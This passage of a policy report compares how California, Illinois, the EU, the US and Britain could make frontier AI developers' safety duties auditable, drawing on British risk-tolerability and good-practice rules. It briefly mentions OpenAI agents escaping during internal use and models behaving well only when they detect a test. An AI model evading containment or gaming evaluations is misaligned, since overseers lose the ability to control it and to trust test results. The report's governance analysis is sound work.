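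Auditors may reliably agree with each other under the Illinois audit, which is half of what makes a duty auditable. Two auditors who compare a specific promise with the records of what the company did should reach the same conclusion. But the audit checks the company's conduct against a framework the company wrote, so an auditor could truthfully certify that a developer had fully followed a weak framework.

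### The European Union's acceptance criteria

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models) to assess and mitigate that risk. Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's July 2025 Code of Practice, which commits them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in another way.

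Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It makes that decision using criteria it has set out in its framework:

1. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, normally based on what a model is capable of. At least one tier must be beyond anything the current model has reached. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the company can define other criteria.
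2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justifies that method.
3. It applies the criteria with a safety margin, to allow for tests that underestimate a model or users who get round a safeguard.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it takes further measures, such as stronger safeguards, a restricted release or withdrawal, and assesses the model again before going ahead.

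This is much better for an auditor than a duty only to publish, because the company has to commit to measurable criteria and the AI Office can ask whether its justification is sound. Since August 2026 the office has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million.

The weakness is that the company still decides how much risk is acceptable. Like New York's deleted ban, the Code's central test limits total risk, and the developer can stop reducing risk once it is below the limit. Suppose the untested filter already puts the model in an acceptable tier. Three more months of testing might be a small burden compared with the deaths it could prevent, but the acceptance test would not require it. The Code also calls for "appropriate" safety mitigations, which gives the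 AI Office some room to demand more. How much more is uncertain, because "appropriate" still has to be interpreted, as "reasonably practicable" was over several decades of British cases.

California and the EU also differ in who sees the evidence. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) points out that California makes developers publish information that the EU has them give directly to regulators. A regulator can see details that a company could not safely publish, particularly about weapons. But outside experts cannot easily check the regulator's conclusion, and California's public summaries, which companies may redact, give them only a little of what they would need.

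### Washington

In September 2026, US senators were discussing a bill that looked much more like the British duty. According to Reuters, in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), AI companies would have to demonstrate that they were taking reasonable precautions to keep their tools from causing harm, and the commerce secretary could request proof. Reuters relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist for this account.

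Requiring proof from the company would work similarly to section 40 of the 1974 Act, which makes the accused show that it could not reasonably have done more. The standard itself sounds looser, because "reasonable precautions" resembles the language of ordinary negligence, which does not presume that a company must adopt a safeguard unless the cost is far out of proportion to the risk. Whether anyone could audit such a duty would depend on what counted as proof and what the secretary could do if the proof was inadequate.

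In October, the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In November, Ziosi still described the federal government as grappling with the questions California had faced, which suggests that the senators' discussions had not yet produced a law.

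A voluntary commitment can still have some legal effect. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A large developer that signed the Joint Commitment could therefore face a penalty in California for misleading the public about whether it was keeping the commitment, but not for openly abandoning it.

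### What companies have promised

Because the state laws enforce companies' own frameworks, their effect depends heavily on what the frameworks contain. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion and gave supporting quotations and reasons for every score.

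Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the median was 20% and the best practices would have earned 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

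By contrast, even a combination of the best practices in risk analysis reached only 28%. This may partly reflect a lack of effort, but it may also be that nobody yet knows how to do the analysis well. Without a usable estimate of the risk, a company cannot weigh a safeguard's cost against the risk it removes, as a British-style duty would require.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they are willing to accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that never states its tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies some level of risk it will accept. Outsiders cannot see that level or tell when it rises.

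The study recommends pairing a measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, a company might promise that if its model raises novices' success rate on a laboratory task above a stated figure, it will not release the model until its filter blocks a stated share of harmful requests. An auditor could check both figures. The company would also have to explain why blocking that share keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance, which would be harder to check.

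Company frameworks often used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for decisions as important as pausing development. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified risks. Companies generally addressed loss of control by describing research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

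The exact scores warrant caution. The benchmark comes largely from an earlier paper whose lead author also worked on this one, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with SaferAI about what a framework should contain. Scoring also involved judgment, and the researchers assessed written commitments, which may be better or worse than companies' actual practices. A company might write vaguely to avoid legal trouble but test thoroughly. Even then, the attorney general can enforce only what the company wrote down under SB 53. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

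SB 53 may make the problem worse, because a company can now be penalized for missing a specific promise but is fairly safe if it promises only to do what it considers appropriate. Companies do have a reputational reason to be specific, since the researchers publish the scores and some customers and employees care about them. A general duty to reduce risk would remove most of the advantage of vagueness, because a company would have to justify its decision however its framework was worded.

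### Anthropic's change of policy

Companies can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. The company committed to stop training or hold back the model if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version, which dropped the commitment to pause even if other developers continued.

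Anthropic's new policy separates the measures the company plans to take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It also introduces regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety work, whose targets are goals rather than firm commitments. An auditor therefore has more information about the company's risks but no longer has the clearest rule for judging its decisions.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might need government help to meet some of the strongest security requirements.

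The argument about competition is serious and may be correct, but it would fit badly into the British duty. Section 3 of the 1974 Act concerns the risks an employer's own business creates for other people. A chemical company could not defend a leaking tank by saying that if it closed the plant, a worse company would take its customers. Anthropic would presumably answer that chemical companies don't have a race to influence, and that a safer developer at the frontier reduces the danger from everyone else. If a court accepted that answer, every developer that believed itself safer than its rivals could use it, and an auditor would have to judge the whole industry's behaviour to assess one decision.

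A legal duty would weaken the argument because it would also bind competitors, at least those within the law's reach. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore partly a case for regulation, and it also shows why a voluntary framework is a poor substitute.

SB 53 would not have prevented this sort of change. Anthropic publishes a separate framework to comply with the California law, but the law lets a developer weaken a commitment in such a framework if it publishes the new version and a justification on time, and does not require anyone to find the justification convincing.

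### The British committee's proposals

Britain has no equivalent law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found in October that they had not used it. That month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began taking evidence on AI safety. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs that they had left over safety concerns, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth*, appeared on 18 November.

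The committee identified ten gaps in the British system. One concerns the standard, since nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Five concern evidence: the government has no statutory power to examine a model, no independent body verifies companies' safety claims, developers need not provide evidence of safety before release, they need not report incidents, and whistleblowers have too little protection. Another gap is that no one has the power to restrict or halt a deployment.

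Another gap is that Britain lacks adequate controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models before release, which is when the OpenAI agents escaped in the summer. Britain also lacks strong safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. The tenth gap is that people who suffer harm lack adequate means of redress.

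The list covers most of what an auditor would need, but none of the ten gaps is specifically about recording the options a developer considered and rejected. A requirement for safety evidence before release could include such a record, but a company can provide excellent evidence about the filter it chose without mentioning a better one it rejected.

The committee suggests that filling the gaps may require five approaches together: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It considers each limited on its own.

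The duty to prevent harm is the proposal closest to the 1974 Act. Read literally, the duty is absolute, so compliance would depend only on whether a developer's model caused harm, not on how careful the developer had been. An auditor could not assess compliance before harm occurred. Adding "so far as is reasonably practicable" would solve that problem, since the auditor could then examine the developer's decisions at any time, but deciding what is reasonable would be difficult.

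The duty would also need an enforcer. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation, and the committee warns that companies might not hand over a model before its release, report incidents or act on the institute's concerns. To close these gaps, a regulator would need powers to demand a model, require incident reports and stop a release. HSE and ONR already have comparable powers over factories and reactors. Such powers would be harder to use on AI developers, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models and the committee accepts that those companies are outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British regulator might keep a model off the British market, but it could do little about one that anyone can download from abroad.

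Governments normally take up to two months to answer a select committee, so a reply to this report would be due in January 2027. In September, before the inquiry opened, the AI minister wrote to the committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026), which neither promised a statutory duty nor ruled one out.

The committee said that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. California leaves that decision to the developer. In the EU, the developer decides first and then defends its criteria to a regulator.

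## Setting the level of risk that no cost can justify

Alongside the duty, British regulators set an upper limit on risk through a policy called the tolerability of risk framework. HSE first developed the framework for nuclear power stations, then extended it to hazards in general in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). To do the same for frontier AI, someone would have to set a level of catastrophic risk that no benefit could justify, and an auditor would have to be able to tell whether a developer was above it.

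### Three regions of risk

HSE would rule out an activity in the top, unacceptable region whatever its benefits, unless the operator can bring the risk down or there is an exceptional reason to continue. People live with a risk in the tolerable region for benefits such as electricity or jobs, on the understanding that the operator has assessed it properly, reduced it to ALARP and will keep reviewing it. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are small enough that HSE would not usually ask for further reductions. The legal duty still applies there, so an operator cannot skip a cheap safeguard merely because the risk is already low.

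HSE combined three older approaches that each work badly alone. Fixed limits give everyone a minimum of protection, but they tend to push regulators into planning for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on risk. Requiring the best technology ignores cost, so a furniture maker, in HSE's example, would have to install the equipment that keeps a medicines factory clinically clean. The combined framework ignores cost only for the highest risks, where the fixed limit applies.

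European rules on medical devices required manufacturers to reduce every risk "as far as possible", without considering cost. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) reports that the bodies that certify devices no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk, and that some consultants told clients to put their cost analysis in a separate document. An auditor would then see a file without the manufacturer's real reasoning.

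The table gives HSE's figures and the main accident figures from ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). All of them are chances per year.

| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of a member of the public (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| One accident that kills 50 or more (HSE) | 1 in 5,000 | No figure |
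| Death of any one person, on or off the site, from a nuclear accident (ONR) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Nuclear accidents at one site that kill 100 or more (ONR) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

HSE based the workers' limit on risks that some workers already ran. Risktec, a consultancy, explains that 1 in 1,000 was roughly the risk for miners, quarry workers, demolition crews and deep-sea fishermen. HSE made the limit ten times stricter for the public, who have the risk imposed on them. HSE admits that these limits "rarely bite". Even dangerous industries were well inside the workers' limit in 1999/2000, when the death rate was about 1 in 14,600 in mining and 1 in 21,400 in construction.

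The limits are also policy and not law, apart from some legal limits on radiation dose. ONR says that no legal duty requires a risk to be tolerable. It can still enforce its limits in practice because nobody may run a nuclear site without a licence. If a plant is above a limit, ONR lets it continue only if the operator shows it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term. ONR then asks for a plan to reduce it. No British regulator licenses AI models, so a similar policy for AI would have no force unless Parliament wrote the limit into a statute or created a licence.

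ONR's exception exists because some facilities, such as stores of hazardous nuclear material, cannot simply be switched off. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could not rely on that reason, because it can switch the model off. A developer that has published a model's weights is in a position closer to that of the nuclear store's operator, because it cannot recall the copies. That is a reason to apply the limit before publication, while publication can still be refused.

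### Accidents that kill many people

Limits on individual risk miss much of what people fear about large accidents. A chemical works might add very little to each neighbour's yearly chance of dying and still be able to kill everyone on a street in one accident. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for societal risk, the chance of one event that kills many people. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

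This criterion came from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations stood next to a large population. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE adopted that judgment as a benchmark for other major sites.

Risk analysts usually express societal risk as a line on a graph, called an FN curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. HSE's document gives only the single point at 50 deaths and refers readers elsewhere for ways of extending it. The simplest way is inverse proportion, so that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. Since 50 multiplied by 1/5,000 is 0.01, the limit becomes:

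F(N) = 0.01 ÷ N

Suppose a site could have three kinds of accident: a fire that kills 10 people once in 2,000 years, an explosion that kills 60 once in 10,000 years, and a gas release that kills 300 once in 20,000 years. To find F for each number of deaths, the analyst adds the frequencies of all accidents that kill at least that many people.

| Deaths, at least | Estimated frequency per year | Limit on the line | Result |
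|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,540 | 1 in 1,000 | Within the limit |
| 60 | 1 in 6,670 | 1 in 6,000 | Within the limit |
| 300 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 30,000 | Over the limit |

The site meets HSE's published criterion, because accidents that kill 50 or more happen less than once in 5,000 years. It fails the extended line because of the gas release. The extension can therefore change a decision, so an auditor would need to know who authorised it.

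Regulators disagree on where to set such a limit, even for accidents far smaller than an AI catastrophe. At 100 deaths the formula gives 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times looser than ONR's limit for a nuclear site. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports a survey of criteria for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Britain's limit for transporting dangerous substances was 1 in 10,000 a year, and Switzerland's for fixed installations and tunnels was 1 in a billion. These limits cover different activities, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 100,000-fold gap.

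### From 50 deaths to 8 billion

For an event that kills 10,000 people, the formula gives a limit of 0.01 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in a million a year. For one that kills all 8 billion people alive, it gives about 1 in 800 billion.

The first figure has some meaning, but not much. It applies the line to 200 times as many deaths as the point HSE chose, and HSE warned that its criterion might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The choice of slope also matters. Inverse proportion expresses no special aversion to large disasters, because an activity exactly on the line would kill on average one person every 43 years through accidents with 10 to 100 deaths, the same through accidents with 100 to 1,000, and so on for each tenfold increase. If the permitted frequency fell with the square of the number of deaths, which would express such an aversion, the limit for 10,000 deaths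 would be 1 in 200 million a year. Still, nuclear engineers already work with numbers like 1 in a million a year, and a government could defend that figure as a statement of how safe it wants an industry to be.

The limit for extinction, by contrast, is 1 in 800 billion a year, or once in nearly 60 times the age of the universe. No test or expert could show that a model was below that limit, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis would be far greater. Even an estimate of one in a million a year would be 800,000 times the limit. The limit therefore cannot be used to tell a careful developer from a careless one, and applied literally it would ban any model that might conceivably cause extinction.

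The limit on individual risk, by contrast, is too lenient for extinction. If everybody died, each person's risk would equal the probability of the event. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of human extinction would therefore be at HSE's limit for members of the public, although it amounts to about a 1% chance per century, which few people would call tolerable. The two limits come from the same document but differ by a factor of 80 million when the hazard is extinction, which suggests that neither was made for it. Counting deaths also leaves out everyone who would have lived later, and HSE concedes that there are no agreed weights for harm to future generations.

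A non-numerical part of HSE's framework is a better guide. HSE accepts that society may find some consequences "too extreme, however small the likelihood". It also puts an activity in the unacceptable region if control is so difficult that nobody could be confident of achieving it. Britain banned the manufacture of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, on this ground because the chemical vaporises easily and is very hard to contain. For extinction risk, an auditor could ask whether the developer has a method of control that independent experts trust for a model this capable. People might disagree about the answer, but they would have existing evidence to judge it by.

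### What ONR is changing

In July 2026, ONR (2026) consulted on revising its numerical targets, which would become "risk indicators". The lower boundary of the tolerable region, until now the Basic Safety Objective, would become the Regulatory Focus Level. Inspectors should not seek further improvements when a plant meets that level. Several of the values would also rise. For example, the level for a person off the site would rise from a yearly radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts to 0.1.

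ONR emphasises that the new levels are not targets for operators. Its earlier guidance had already warned that the old objectives were no reason to stop looking for improvements, so the new name seems to address a known problem. When a regulator publishes a number to direct its own attention, companies may design to that number and improve no further. An AI regulator would face the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because developers can tune a model to a published test much faster than an operator can rebuild a reactor.

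The consultation document does not mention any change to the upper limits or the figures for 100 deaths, though these may not be settled yet. In its March 2026 response to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, the government promised an independent expert panel on how regulators and industry interpret the tolerability framework. ONR intends to update its own framework after the panel reports. ONR hoped to publish the revised principles by the end of 2026.

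### Proposals for AI risk thresholds

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or by other factors. Also in 2024, Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote that companies had based their thresholds on capabilities and had no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

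Thresholds for frontier AI can be based on compute, capability or risk. A compute threshold is set at a number of calculations used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so it serves as a first filter. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. A risk threshold limits the probability of a given harm. For example, it might require that a model not raise the yearly chance of a biological attack with over 1,000 deaths by more than a stated amount.

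Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds in principle. A number fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the risk it has found is acceptable. It also allows the same level of protection against different dangers. With capability thresholds, a company might accidentally allow far more risk from cyberattacks than from biology. And a risk threshold leaves developers free to find better safeguards.

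Their main objection is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There is little accident data, and the relevant knowledge is split, because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. A firm limit would also reward low estimates, and there is plenty of room in the assumptions to produce one. They therefore recommend an indirect method:

1. Decide how much risk of a particular harm is acceptable.
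2. Map the ways in which a model could lead to that harm.
3. Work out at which level of capability the risk would pass the limit without further safeguards, and which safeguards would bring it back down.
4. Test models against that level of capability, and let the result largely decide what happens.

An auditor could use test records to check the fourth step. The second and third steps depend on judgment, but the developer would have to write that judgment down, and other experts could challenge it. Without the first step, nobody could tell whether the capability threshold was in the right place.

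Behrens and Özcan favour firm limits more strongly in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. They found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to prove that they meet it, whereas AI relied mainly on companies' own loosely defined conditions. American nuclear operators have to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, but Behrens and Özcan note that numbers play a smaller part in Britain, where ONR judges each plant's case individually. Their comparison is therefore stronger support for having government define the acceptable risk than for defining it as a number.

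Regulators that routinely use numerical risk estimates also have doubts about them. HSE warns that numerical estimates used alone can mislead and lead to decisions that are not safe enough. ONR does not apply its risk framework to security, because the threat comes from an "intelligent adversary" whose deliberate acts are hard to estimate numerically. It relies instead on the state's assessment of the threat, the attractiveness and vulnerability of the target and the harm an attack could do.

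This is a serious problem for AI limits because misuse also involves an intelligent adversary. Unlike a faulty valve, a terrorist stopped by one filter will try another way. Loss of control could raise the same difficulty if a model behaves well only when it detects a test. So the most direct British precedent for misuse is ONR's approach to security, which has no numerical limit. A number could still express the overall ambition, as in the first step above, provided nobody treats a developer's estimate as a measurement.

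### Per model, per company or for the whole industry

A risk limit means little unless it is clear what the limit applies to. Suppose the government set a limit of 1 in a million a year for an AI-caused event that kills 10,000 people, and ten companies each ran five models. If the limit applied to each model and every model was exactly at it, the industry's total risk would be about 1 in 20,000 a year, assuming the risks are independent. If the limit applied to the whole industry, each model's equal share would be 1 in 50 million a year.

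A limit per model is the easiest to administer but also the easiest to evade, since a company could split one product into several models. HSE closed a similar gap for industrial sites by assessing everything one company controls within a site boundary together against its criterion. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on the combined risk from all the models a company runs or has released, including those it uses only internally. A limit per company is probably the most workable for an auditor, because one organisation holds all the evidence.

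If each company has its own risk limit, the total risk can still rise as the number of companies grows. Only a government could hold the total steady, and it would then have to divide a fixed allowance of risk between established developers and newcomers.

The limit should also depend on the range of harms it covers. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch: flying debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the overall level about the same. Likewise, an AI limit that covered only biological attacks should be stricter than one that covered every kind of catastrophe.

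Koessler and colleagues raise two further difficulties. First, a limit on risk over 12 months would suit company planning, but a biological weapon might take several years to develop and so fall outside it. Second, they generally prefer to count only the risk a model adds to what existed before, but if that baseline includes rivals' models, each company could justify a dangerous release by pointing to the others. Excluding rivals' models from the baseline would prevent this.

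### Limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of line. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in an essay that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model scores lower. (Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call loss.) Mowshowitz thought perplexity was a good candidate for one of the measures used for these purposes.

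On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Their argument is close to HSE's reason for banning an activity that nobody can confidently control.

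Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve problems and write code. A model could therefore become much more capable during this stage without breaching a limit based on loss alone.

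Risk depends not only on a model's capability but also on who can use it, how well its safeguards work and how prepared society is, so even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk. Suppose a developer keeps one copy of a model on a secure server for 20 vetted scientists and publishes another for anyone to download. Both copies have the same perplexity, but the second is far more dangerous. A weaker model with no safeguards could also be riskier than a stronger one under tight control.

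Capability limits have one great advantage, which is that an auditor can repeat a capability measurement more easily than an estimate of catastrophic risk. A limit could serve as a checkpoint where a developer must stop and produce evidence. The difficult part of OpenAI's proposal is then deciding which safeguards are adequate at each checkpoint, which requires a judgment about how much remaining risk is acceptable.

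### Who may draw the line

Technical knowledge helps people estimate a risk but gives them no special authority to decide how much of it others should bear. Sir Frank Layfield made this point after his inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond, because "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE developed its tolerability framework from that recommendation.

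There is less agreement about which public body should decide. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for AI. NEI Magazine reported that the nuclear taskforce wanted the government, not individual regulators, to define the national standard, and the Commons committee took a similar view of AI. Giving ministers the decision makes sense because they answer to voters. But they also want investment and growth, so they should have to publish the limit and their reasons before a particular company asks for permission. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would add meaningful input from the people a system affects.

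Developers have the weakest claim to set the limit, because they gain from a looser one while others carry most of the risk. The EU's Code lets them propose acceptance criteria, but a regulator can challenge their justification. Even OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, though it added that OpenAI did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

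Having national governments set the limit does not solve that problem either. Ministers could decide for Canvey Island because the people at risk were British and could vote them out. A British limit on AI would also affect the safety of people in countries that had no say in it, and limits set in Washington or Beijing would affect Britain in the same way. An international agreement would have the best claim to legitimacy, but until one exists, a limit that an elected government has published and defended is better than one that a developer has chosen for itself.

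## Using established good practice as the first test

Below the tolerability limit, British inspectors usually start with relevant good practice and turn to cost-benefit analysis only where good practice doesn't cover the risk. Good practice is the easiest part of the duty to audit, because comparing a machine guard with a published standard takes far less judgment than weighing money against lives. But frontier AI has few published standards, and developers wrote most of the candidates themselves.

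### What counts as good practice

Under HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), a risk control counts as good practice if HSE has decided that it meets the legal duty, provided that a company uses it properly and in a situation it suits. A control therefore doesn't qualify merely because everybody uses it. HSE must also have decided that it is good enough. (HSE (2025) is reviewing its guidelines from that period, so some details may change.)

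Where good practice fully meets the duty, HSE does not expect a company to weigh the risk, cost and feasibility of each control again, because whoever set the standard will already have considered them. The company is still legally responsible for meeting the duty.

A "practice" can be almost anything that reduces risk. ONR includes equipment, training, maintenance schedules, decision-making processes and methods of risk analysis, so a way of testing an AI model could qualify as well as a filter. ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court:

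1. Approved Codes of Practice, which have a special status in law
2. guidance that the regulator has published
3. other written sources, such as national and international standards and guidance from industry or professional bodies
4. unwritten practices that are well established across an industry.

ONR discourages companies from mixing standards when one covers the whole subject. AI would need a similar rule, because a developer could otherwise take the weakest clause from each rival's framework and call the result industry practice.

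ONR's current policy on the subject is *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*, dated 30 September 2026. In a summary reprinted alongside Wangmo's article, ONR emphasises that good practice is a regulatory concept and that no law prescribes it. A company may choose another approach, but ONR then normally expects evidence that the alternative reduces risk at least as much.

The policy followed some confusion about the concept. People sometimes misunderstood and misapplied it, so the energy department commissioned a workshop, according to ONR's *Exploring Relevant Good Practice in the nuclear industry* (2025). ONR later set up a team to correct misunderstandings through further workshops, as it reported in *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). If nuclear engineers and inspectors still need workshops on good practice, AI developers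 and a new regulator would probably need much more help.

The 2026 policy also lets inspectors draw on practice from outside the nuclear industry, which would be useful for AI. A developer protecting a model's weights faces many of the same thieves as a bank or a defence contractor, so it could start from their security standards. *Ways of Working* (2025), guidance from the energy department (DESNZ), encourages this sort of borrowing. A company may be able to rely on a practice without a new study if others have already applied it to a hazard, regulators have accepted it, and it is "genuinely relevant" to the circumstances. Borrowing will help much less with stopping a model from explaining how to make a pathogen, because no other industry has had to prevent its product from doing this.

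### The legal force of an approved code

Under section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, HSE can approve a code of practice that gives practical guidance on the Act's general duties. HSE may write the code itself or approve all or part of someone else's. Before approving a code, it must consult the appropriate government departments and other bodies, then obtain a minister's consent.

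Section 17 sets out what happens if HSE prosecutes a company that did not follow the code:

1. Ignoring the code is not an offence in itself. The charge has to be a breach of the underlying duty.
2. The prosecution can put the relevant part of the code in evidence.
3. If the prosecution proves that the company did not follow that part, the court treats the matter it covers as proved.
4. The company can still escape by satisfying the court that it complied in some other way.

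A company that follows the code has done enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers. *Functions of ONR*, part of the explanatory notes to the Energy Act 2013, describes ONR's similar power to issue codes for the nuclear industry.

Suppose an approved code required AI developers to have outside experts attack a biological-weapons filter for eight weeks before release. A developer that stopped after two weeks would have to show that it had achieved the same result by other means. Completing all eight weeks would meet the developer's duty on the length of testing, but not on risks the code left out, such as theft of the model. Section 40 already requires a company to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The code would give both sides, and an auditor, a specific figure for judging whether the company had done enough testing.

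HSE can approve a code on section 3, the duty to protect the public. If section 3 covers the release of an AI model at all, HSE could approve a code for developers without a new Act of Parliament. It would need a willing minister and a lot of technical help, presumably from the AI Security Institute. No court has yet applied the duty to AI, so a developer might well challenge the code.

### Removing a hazard before managing it

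British regulators prefer some kinds of control to others. ONR wants a company to eliminate a hazard if it can, for example by switching to a hydraulic fluid that doesn't burn. The reasoning is that elimination doesn't depend on guards, which can break, or on people, who can forget. The next choice is to reduce the hazard, perhaps by keeping less of a dangerous chemical on site. Controlling or mitigating the hazard comes last, and here ONR prefers robust engineering to procedures that staff must remember, and measures that protect everybody to measures that protect one person. HSE applies the same preferences when deciding whether to recognise a practice as good practice.

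For a model that might help with biological weapons, elimination could mean not building the model or removing the most dangerous material from its training data. Offering the model only to vetted laboratories would reduce the hazard. An automatic filter is an engineered control. A usage policy that forbids weapons research is a procedure, and it relies on people who want to do that research choosing to obey it.

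The order is harder to apply to AI than to hydraulic fluid. A replacement fluid does the same job as the old one, but removing the virology that helps a terrorist also makes the model less useful to somebody designing a vaccine. Removal may also be incomplete, since a user can sometimes supply the missing documents. A developer will often have good reasons to move down the list, but an auditor should expect to see those reasons and evidence that the developer considered the higher options before building the filter.

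### What developers already have in common

The best available survey of AI practice is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, compared the published policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy, but the survey's other elements were less common.

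| Element | Policies that include it | Policies that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

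Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had every element. On this evidence, a regulator could reasonably say that a frontier developer should test its models for dangerous capabilities, protect the weights, put safeguards on what it releases and know in advance what would make it stop. A company that did none of this would have trouble defending itself.

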